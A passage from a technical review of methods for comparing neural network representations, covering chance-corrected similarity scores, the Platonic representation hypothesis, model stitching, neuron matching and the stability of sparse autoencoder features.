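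Chance levels for the CCA family do not follow the d/n rule. The chance level of mean CCA is highest when a layer has about as many units as there are inputs, and it declines in wider layers. The chance level of PWCCA rises towards its maximum once the layer has more units than there are inputs. The chance level of SVCCA hardly depends on width.

Width also inflates the scores of layers that are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers share only part of their signal, their measured CKA still approaches 1 as the layers widen and the number of inputs stays fixed. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier reported that wider networks learn more similar layers, with CKA approaching 1, but they compared all widths on the same test images, so some of that rise may be due to the inflation.

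Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Deeper networks have more pairs, and so more opportunities for a high score by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

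Gröger and colleagues correct for width as follows:

1. Compute the score s in the usual way.
2. Shuffle the inputs in one network, so that its activations for one image line up with the other network's activations for a random image. Compute the score again, and repeat this 200 to 500 times.
3. Set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of all these scores.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

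A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 when τ is 0.5, but 0.5 when τ is 0.2. The method works for any score with a known maximum, because shuffling removes the relationship between the two layers and changes nothing else about either one.

To correct for depth, the researcher must apply each shuffle to all layers at once and then take the score of the best layer pair, just as for the real data. The threshold is then based on the best of equally many chance scores. In simulations with unrelated layers, correcting each pair separately and then picking the best still gave inflated results.

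The correction assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The chance levels matter most for a much-discussed claim about large networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow and train on more data and tasks, they converge on one representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The training data correspond to the shadows, and the shared representation is a statistical model of the reality that casts them. If networks trained on different tasks converge, networks trained on the same task should too.

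Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more nearest neighbours in common. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the second comparison with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. The layers were between 0.19 and 8 times as wide as the number of inputs. By the simple formula above, the chance level of CKA would range from about 0.16 to 0.89, so any trend with size was suspect.

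The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one layer fits the other after the best possible rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the ten-nearest-neighbour score, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of score, so vision and language models do share some overall geometry. But most of the evidence that stronger models share more of it disappeared. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other.

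That hypothesis contrasts local with global agreement, but CKA and neighbour scores also differ in another way. CKA depends on numerical similarities, while a neighbour score depends only on which inputs are on the list. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates the two differences. It uses a global score that disregards distances, the fraction of links that the minimum spanning trees of two networks have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs.

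With the same 204 pairs and the same correction, tree overlap rose with model capability much as neighbour overlap did, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure. However, much of the tree reflects local structure, because it always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The two scores were therefore likely to agree.

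In their second, more informative experiment, they gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks, and gradually made this penalty stricter. At the mildest setting, a link whose length differs by 10% has a weight of 0.91, and the neighbour score kept 85.6% of its original value. At the next setting, such a link has a weight of 0.39, and the score kept 39.2%. At the third, the link has almost no weight, and the score kept 5.8%. The tree score fell by almost the same proportions, and the upward trend with model capability flattened for both scores.

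These results fit Gröger and colleagues' finding that models are far more alike in which inputs are neighbours than in how close those neighbours are. But the settings are strict, and the first two percentages would roughly fit typical differences in length of 10 to 15%, which is a small difference in geometry.

Researchers also dispute what the neighbour score measures. With 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, so the "neighbours" of a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in larger collections. The ten-neighbour score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. They also found that the trend with language-model strength levels off for recent models.

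Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but little fine detail. On this view, the local agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is the same coarse overlap that CKA detects. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours out of millions are much closer to an input than the ten nearest out of a thousand.

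The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that vision and language models agree at a fine-grained level. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the collection grew. So networks that learned from the same kind of data do pass the finer test.

These results are encouraging for networks trained on the same task, though the experiments mostly didn't test such networks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closer by comparing models that learn to predict how the same environment will change. It reports evidence that the models converge, within limits that depend on their architecture.

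### Layers that pack in more features than they have units

Chance makes unrelated layers look alike. Related layers can also look different, and shuffling cannot correct that error. Many researchers think that networks represent more features, or individual patterns, than they have units, which is possible because only a few features are present in any one input. This is called superposition.

The four points from the first example can show the problem. Suppose two networks each detect the same four features using two units, and only one feature is present at a time:

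| Feature present | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Either network's activations identify the feature with certainty, so the two layers contain exactly the same knowledge. Yet CKA is 0.5, mean CCA is 0.5, and a linear map from A explains only half the variance in B. The networks differ in which features they place opposite each other, with feature 1 opposite feature 3 in A and opposite feature 2 in B.

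A single nonlinear step solves this. If A's activations are (a, b), then ReLU(a), ReLU(b), ReLU(−a) and ReLU(−b) each respond to exactly one feature, and a linear map can turn these four values into B's activations. In Liang and colleagues' terms, the layers are fully consistent at order 1 but only half consistent at order 0. So some of what their method assigns to the nonlinear branches could be the same features encoded differently.

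*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the effect can be. It models each layer as a linear mixture of n features in m units, so CKA depends only on how the two layers pack the features. If the packings are random and independent and m is much smaller than n, the expected score is about m/n. For example, two networks that pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units in this way would have a CKA of about 0.09. Simulations closely matched the theory.

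Superposition can even reverse a ranking. In the simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features had a higher CKA than pairs with identical features, because the identical pairs packed their features more tightly. Superposition is also another possible explanation for why similarity rises with model size. Larger models may simply have more room for their features, which would make the features they always shared easier to detect with a linear score. Gröger and colleagues' correction would not remove such a trend, because it subtracts only the score that unrelated layers would get.

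Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the features themselves, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In simulations where the features were sparse enough to recover, comparing the extracted features restored most of the lost similarity.

Liu and colleagues also tried this on two pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP. For most of the layers, the features extracted from one model predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. That fits the theory, but part of the improvement comes from training the autoencoders to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's features as well as from its own. The features were therefore trained for much the same prediction that the test measured.

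The size of the effect in real networks also depends on how differently the two networks pack their features. The m/n result assumes independent packings, but two networks with the same architecture and training data may well arrange their features similarly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that their theory doesn't account for the fact that real features tend to occur together.

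## Can one network compute with another network's activations?

Similarity scores compare two layers without testing whether the rest of a network could use either one. Model stitching tests this directly, by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another:

1. Take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Cut both at a chosen layer, keeping the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
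3. Train a small map, the stitch, to turn the sender's activations into inputs for the receiver's remaining layers.
4. Measure the combined network's accuracy on new inputs and subtract it from the receiver's own accuracy.

The difference is the stitching penalty. If the receiver scores 93% and the combined network 91%, the penalty is two percentage points.

The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Most researchers use a linear map with an offset. In convolutional networks, this is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same map at every position in the image. It can mix the units at one position but can't combine information from different positions. Between two layers with 64 units per position, it has only 64 · 64 + 64 = 4,160 adjustable numbers.

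### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their receiver was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their three senders were another network trained on ImageNet, one trained on photographs of places, and one trained on a mixture of the two. The table gives the error on ImageNet after stitching. The receiver alone had an error of 43%.

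| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer, the error was over 99%, so one network could not usefully compute with another's raw activations. Adding the layer made two networks trained on the same task almost interchangeable up to the fourth layer. For the places network, the added error grew to 22 percentage points by the fifth layer, which fits the common view that early layers detect general patterns and later ones specialise.

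In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) tested pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, including ResNets of various sizes and a vision transformer, and stitched each pair at every layer. Stitching never lowered accuracy by more than about 3 points. On ImageNet, they stitched layers from networks trained without labels into an ordinary classifier, which lowered accuracy by up to 5 points.

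They took this as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. The name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. As a control, they stitched in a network with random, untrained weights. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer was not just learning the task from scratch.

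Bansal and colleagues also found that stitching can improve a network. When they replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, its accuracy rose. A symmetric score such as CKA measures how much two networks differ, but not which one has the better layers.

### Fitting the stitch to activations or to labels

There are two ways to train a stitch. Direct matching makes the converted activations as close as possible to the receiver's own activations for the same inputs, much like the order-0 part of Liang and colleagues' reconstruction. Task-loss matching adjusts the stitch until the combined network gives the right answers, without comparing the converted activations to the receiver's. Lenc and Vedaldi used the second method, as did Bansal and colleagues.

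Task-loss matching can succeed where direct matching fails, because the right answer may require much less than the right activations. Suppose the sender and receiver each have one unit at the cut, and the receiver's later layers answer "dog" if its unit is negative and "bird" if it is positive:

| Image | Sender's activation, a | Receiver's own activation | Direct matching: 0.12a + 0.02 | Task-loss matching: 2a − 3 |
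|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | −1 | 0.14 | −1 |
| Bird | 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Bird | 3 | 1 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Bird | 10 | 1 | 1.22 | 17 |

The direct-matching formula is the linear map with the smallest squared error, but it makes the receiver classify the dog as a bird. With the task-loss formula, the receiver gets every answer right, even though the squared error is over a hundred times larger. This formula also gives the receiver an activation of 17, although the receiver's own activation never goes above 1.

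Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared the two methods on pairs of convolutional networks with different starting weights. At most layers, task-loss matching produced stitched ResNet-20s that were nearly as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the originals. Stitching after the first convolution gave the worst result, 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching often worked fairly well, but accuracy collapsed at several layers.

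The gap also appeared when they limited the stitch to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Direct matching uses those few dimensions to capture the largest variations in the activations, while task-loss matching can use them to capture whatever the later layers need. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to lower CKA while maintaining accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

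Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that this freedom makes task-loss matching a poor measure of similarity. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, stitched layers within and between networks, and checked which pairs had the highest accuracy. Within a single network, each layer should be most similar to itself. Task-loss matching identified the layer itself as the best match only 64% of the time in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers, while direct matching was always correct.

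Between two ResNets, task-loss matching found the corresponding layer 35% of the time. Direct matching found it 66% of the time when judged by stitched accuracy and 93% of the time when judged by how closely the activations matched. CKA found it 96% of the time. On pairs of transformers, none of these methods did better than 35%.

Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally produces. In most cases, the detectors could distinguish the output of task-loss stitches from the receiver's own activations almost perfectly. The stitches relied on the receiver's response to unfamiliar inputs, like the 17 in the example. This may explain why Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) had found, in *Model Stitching*, that even layers at very different depths can be stitched with high accuracy.

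### Networks that rely on different cues

Bansal and colleagues reasoned that two networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built counterexamples. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with red for every 0, green for every 1, and so on, so a network could classify the images by shape or by colour.

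One experiment controlled which cue each network used. The shape network was trained on digits with random background colours, so only shape predicted the label, and the colour network was trained on the same kind of image with the colour as the label. The colour network was then stitched into the shape network using the original images, in which colour and shape agree. At all five layers tested, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

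The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, even though its task didn't require it. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a sender on plain patches of colour, with no digits, and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They used only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The receiver's accuracy on its own digits was 99.0%, and the stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer.

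They then replaced the sender with ten clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and the stitch connected these to a digit classifier just as well. The same method worked on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but only from the third block of layers onwards. Accuracy was 4.8% when they stitched before the first block, 4.1% before the second, 96.6% before the third, and 100% after that. The receiver's accuracy on real photographs was 76.1%.

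Smith and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into a network trained to recognise ten birds by their songs, and fed it photographs from ten ImageNet classes. When the two were joined just before the final classification step, the stitched network was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own task. Accuracy fell to 15.4% when they were joined at the earliest point tested.

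Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations are already well clustered. If the red images lie close together, a linear map can move them to where zeros normally lie in the receiver's activations. They also stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch so that the network would classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. This worked too, especially at later layers, which supports their explanation. Accuracy fell when they made the random clusters noisy enough to overlap.

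The clustering explanation weakens the evidence from late-layer stitches much more than the evidence from early-layer ones. Late layers of any good classifier separate the classes, so almost any two classifiers should be compatible there. Early layers of a photograph classifier generally don't separate the classes, and the random clusters and the birdsong stitch failed at those layers. Colour is an exception, because the pixels alone separate it. But Smith and colleagues trained each large stitch for only 20 passes through the data, without tuning, and say that longer training might have made some of the failed ones work.

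They also question whether a stitch can show that one network's layers are better than another's. Stitching the colour network into the shape network improved accuracy, but at some layers so did the reverse, and the two networks' layers can't each be better than the other's. The improvement that Bansal and colleagues found with more training data may still reflect better early layers, but higher accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

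### Testing what the sender ignores

A colour network gives nearly the same activations for a red 0 and a plain red patch, but a shape network does not. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) use this difference to tell such networks apart. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations at the cut almost match those for the original image. They then train the stitch on these synthetic images and test it on real ones.

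The training target is the receiver's own response to the synthetic image. If both networks ignore the same features, the receiver responds to the synthetic image much as it would to the original, and the stitch learns a useful conversion. If the sender uses only colour, the synthetic image may be a red blur, and the response of a receiver that uses shape contains no information about zeros. The stitch then learns the wrong conversion and fails on real images. Training on the correct labels would defeat the purpose, because the synthetic images keep the labels of the originals.

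Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. One sender had learned to rely on a coloured pixel that the researchers had planted in each image to reveal its class. Ordinary stitching, even with direct matching, made this sender look highly similar to a normal network at late layers, so Balogh and Jelasity's preferred method does not solve the problem Smith and colleagues raised. With the synthetic images, agreement between the stitched network and the receiver soon fell to chance.

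Pairs of ordinary networks also did worse on the new test. Agreement fell faster when the sender had different starting weights than when the receiver was stitched to itself, and faster still when the sender was first trained without labels. Agreement was highest between networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. These results suggest that ordinary networks with different seeds ignore somewhat different aspects of their input. But the synthetic images start as noise and may look nothing like photographs, so two networks could fail the test and still treat every real image the same way.

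### Maps in both directions

A successful stitch from A to B shows that A has the information B's later layers need, but A might contain much more. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) therefore count two layers as functionally similar only if stitching works in both directions.

Their definition uses usable information, meaning information that a limited class of predictors, such as linear maps, can extract. For a given task, the usable information that B has beyond A is

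max(0, L(A→B) − L(B))

where L(B) is the receiver's own prediction loss and L(A→B) is the lowest loss that any allowed stitch from A can achieve. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If B always gives it 0.8 and the best stitched network always gives it 0.6, the losses are 0.22 and 0.51, and B has 0.29 units of usable information that A lacks. Functional similarity requires this quantity to be zero both ways.

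The score is the stitched accuracy divided by the receiver's accuracy, taking the lower of the two directions. A ratio of 0.95 one way and 0.6 the other gives a score of 0.6. Across 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers, the two directions often gave very different results. Layers that could reconstruct each other well were almost always functionally similar, but many functionally similar layers could not reconstruct each other.

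The two-way rule might not detect Smith and colleagues' colour network. On images where colour and shape always agree, either cue is enough to find the label, so good stitches can exist in both directions. A more detailed task would help. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of it. They confirmed the pattern by grouping CIFAR-100's 100 classes into 20. If the task were to name the digit and the colour separately, on images where the two vary independently, a sender that had discarded shape would fail.

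*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) also requires transfer in both directions, but it transfers only part of the activations. An ordinary stitch can rely on information that the sending network encodes but doesn't use, such as traces of shape in a network trained on colour. Grant instead learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information behind a particular behaviour into a few coordinates. He then copies those coordinates into the receiving network's rotated activations, leaves the other coordinates unchanged, and reverses that network's rotation.

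Suppose two networks count objects, and the first has seen two while the second has seen five. If the coordinates copied from the second network into the first hold the count, the first should then behave as if it had seen five. The same rotations must also work when coordinates are copied within a single network, from its activations on one input to its activations on another. Grant reports that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can encode numbers differently depending on the task they were trained for. The method scales better than stitching because comparing ten networks takes ten rotations, whereas stitching every pair in both directions would take 90 stitches.

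### Joining networks without a trained map

In 2023, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues proposed relative representations, a way to join networks without training a stitching layer. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by the cosine similarity between its activations and each anchor's. With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 similarities, whatever the width of the original layer.

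Suppose network A gives two anchors the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gives a new image (0.6, 0.8). The image's relative representation, which lists its cosine similarities to the anchors, is (0.6, 0.8). Network B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length, so the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the image is at (−1.6, 1.2). The cosine similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8, so later layers trained on A's similarities can use B's without conversion.

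The method fails if the networks differ by more than a rotation and a change of scale. If B instead tripled A's second coordinate, the image's similarities would be 0.24 and 0.97. CKA has the same restriction, which makes it sensitive to stretching.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) collects later tests and extensions by the same group. The group used anchors to join networks for image reconstruction, image and text classification, and reinforcement learning, and to compare brain scans of different people exposed to the same stimuli. Some later methods use distances or other geometric properties instead of angles.

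If one network can use another's activations without a trained map, that is better evidence of shared geometry than success with an ordinary stitch, because no training on the combined task can rearrange the clusters. Two networks can still share geometry while relying on different cues. On Smith and colleagues' coloured digits, for example, a red 0 would probably be close to a red 0 anchor in both the network that relies on colour and the one that relies on shape.

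### What a successful stitch establishes

A fixed map cannot restore information about an input that the sender has lost. So if a stitched network is accurate on new inputs, the sender's activations must have contained enough information to tell the classes apart, in a form that the stitch and the receiver's later layers could use. This result is mainly about the sender, because stitching discards the receiver's early layers and so cannot show that they encoded the same patterns.

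The depth of the cut also affects how informative the result is. Near the input, an untrained network is a useful comparison, because layers with random weights can preserve much of the image. Near the output, the natural comparison is a linear classifier trained on the sender's activations. If the classifier does as well as the stitched network, the receiver's later layers have added little, and the result mostly confirms that the sender can do the task.

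A failed stitch is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are dissimilar, because the method is so permissive that it should connect them if they are similar. But Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from random starting values sometimes produced a poor stitch when a good one existed. Starting from the direct-matching solution worked more consistently, so a failed stitch is more convincing evidence of a real difference if training began there.

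## Do the same neurons and features appear in every network?

A stitch can mix all the units in a layer, so it may work even if no unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, looked for such counterparts in four networks closely modelled on AlexNet. They trained the networks on ImageNet from different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They ran the networks on the same held-out photographs and calculated how strongly each unit's activations correlated with those of every unit in the same layer of another network. In convolutional layers, they treated each filter as one unit.

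### Pairing individual units

Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. Best-match pairing matches each unit in the first network with the unit in the second that it correlates with most, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every unit exactly once and picks the set of pairs with the highest total correlation.

The two methods can disagree about whether a unit has a counterpart. Suppose the first network has units 1 and 2, the second has units P and Q, and the correlations are:

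| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Suppose units 1 and 2 in one network have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with unit P in a second network, and 0.2 and 0.3 with unit Q. Best-match pairing matches both units to P. One-to-one matching pairs 1 with P and 2 with Q, because that gives a higher total correlation (0.9 + 0.3) than the reverse (0.2 + 0.8). Unit 2 then looks unique to the first network, although P responds to much the same images. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when, for example, one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five.

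For most first-layer units, both methods chose the same partner. But the best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some units recur almost exactly and others have no close counterpart. The share of units with no match above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

A unit without a counterpart may still detect something that the other network spreads over several units. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map from one network's layer to the other's, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. To predict each unit in the other network, the map used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of units in the two networks often span the same subspace, but that the individual units divide it up differently.

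In the last three convolutional layers, the map predicted poorly even without the penalty, whereas Liang and colleagues' linear map accounted for 82% of the variance in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer. The results may differ because Li and colleagues gave every unit equal weight, while Liang and colleagues' measure depends mostly on the units that vary most. Li and colleagues may also have stopped training the map too early, because a light penalty gave a lower prediction error than no penalty in all five layers, and a fully trained map without a penalty should fit at least as well as one with a penalty.

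### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) made the idea of matching groups precise in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They describe each unit by the list of its activations on all the inputs. A group of units in one network and a group in the other form an approximate match if every unit in each group is close to a weighted sum of the units in the other group. The error can be at most ε times the unit's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. With ε = 0.3, the sum of squared errors can be up to 9% of the sum of squared activations.

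The similarity of two layers is the fraction of all their units that belong to the largest match. The algorithm finds that match by starting with both full layers and deleting any unit that the other layer can't reproduce well enough. It then repeats the test, because each deletion leaves fewer units to reproduce the rest.

Wang and colleagues compared VGG networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using five initializations of each architecture. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deeper networks. It was often higher near the input and output, which they attribute to the networks sharing the same images and labels. Even in those layers, they found very few small groups of matching neurons.

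They were unsure whether the networks really learn different things or the measure is poor. Stitching works, which suggests that the measure is at least partly responsible, and the repeated deletions show how. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated units of equal length, a and b, and network B has one unit equal to (a + b)/√2 and another unrelated to a or b.

The best reconstructions of a and b from B each have an error of 0.71 times the vector's length. If ε is 0.5, the algorithm deletes both. Together they reproduced B's first unit perfectly, but without them nothing in A can reproduce it, so the algorithm deletes that unit too. The similarity is therefore zero, although a linear map would explain half the variance in either direction.

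### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar search on five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. They recorded the activation of every neuron in the feed-forward layers on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four.

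To test whether the match was with a particular neuron, and not one that any mixture of neurons would provide, they repeated the search with random mixtures of the other model's neurons and subtracted the best correlation this gave from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5. A neuron whose correlation averages 0.8 with its best counterparts and 0.35 with the best random mixtures doesn't qualify, because the difference is 0.45.

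By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 were universal, or about 1.3%. The figure was 4.16% for the small GPT-2 and 1.26% for a Pythia model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists, and the choice greatly affects the result. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found 11.3% of the small model's neurons to be universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. Their 5.7% is higher than the earlier 4.16% partly because they compared the models in pairs, so a neuron could count as universal in one pair and not in another.

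The universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. They are usually off and occasionally strongly active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single thing. The most common kind responds to a particular word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, there is a universal neuron that responds to that letter. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, to a position in the text, or to a subject such as medicine. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers raise or lower the probability of a group of possible next tokens, such as years.

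Nandan and colleagues followed these neurons through training. At 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through, 4.7% of neurons were universal, and more than 80% of those stayed universal at later checkpoints. Setting the output of all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, and the effect was largest in the first layer.

They also report that removing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 could lose about 94% of its neurons almost without harm, which is hard to believe, and they don't report how many neurons they removed in this comparison. The experiment supports the claim that universal neurons matter, but it doesn't establish that the other neurons matter little.

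### Two autoencoders trained on one network

Networks may share many features even when few of their neurons match, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Liu and colleagues used to extract features, are meant to separate those responses into individual features. An SAE's encoder calculates how strongly each feature in its dictionary is present, and its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each weighted by its strength. In the common TopK type, only the k strongest features remain active for each token.

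An SAE is a network with random starting weights, so training it twice on the same network's activations can give two different dictionaries. Because the activations are identical, the differences come from the SAEs and are not evidence that a second network would have different features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this disagreement by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

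Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with a smaller dictionary, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a single SAE misses features that a person could understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations rather than giving a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

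Other researchers have reported very different figures with the same threshold of 0.7. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that between 1.1% and 3.9% of features matched across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found an average of about 75%.

| Network | Features in dictionary | Training tokens | Condition for a match | Features matched |
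|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | 42% |
| Gemma and Llama models with 1–2 billion weights | 9,216–18,432 | 1.5 million | Each decoder direction is the other's nearest | 1.1–3.9% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion | Any decoder direction is close enough | 75% |

The condition in the second row, mutual nearest neighbours, is in one respect looser than Paulo and Belrose's, because it ignores the encoder. The low figures are better explained by the small amount of training data than by a strict matching condition. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that strictly matched the reference was 2% with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million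 tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did.

The matching rule can matter just as much. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. Under best-match pairing of decoder directions, 48% of the features had a counterpart, compared with 1.7% under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Requiring the encoder to agree too seems to matter much more than requiring one-to-one pairing. Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one matching and best-match pairing gave nearly the same results, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

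The percentage of matched features can also rise because the dictionary shrinks. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to SAEs for a small Pythia model, the share of strictly matched features rose from under 2% to about 35%. But these percentages include only features still in use, and the penalty reduced the number in use from 16,384 to 1,699 in the SAE they examined most closely. The number of matched features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

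The result can depend entirely on the threshold. Suppose one SAE has three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has the features (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. These are also at right angles to one another and span the same space. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7 and all of them match at 0.6.

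Dictionary size has a less consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. In the middle layer of a Pythia model, Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that the share of features that almost never reappeared rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew fourfold. But that share fell slightly in the middle layer of GPT-2.

### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order and 64 features active per token. They measured each feature's reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About half the features were stable (a rate of at least 95%) and a tenth were unstable (at most 5%).

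Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features did far more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on that reconstruction. They removed random sets of each kind, with four times as many unstable features because those were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features). Rarity alone can't explain the result, since 4 · 0.18% is 0.72%, which is more than 0.44%.

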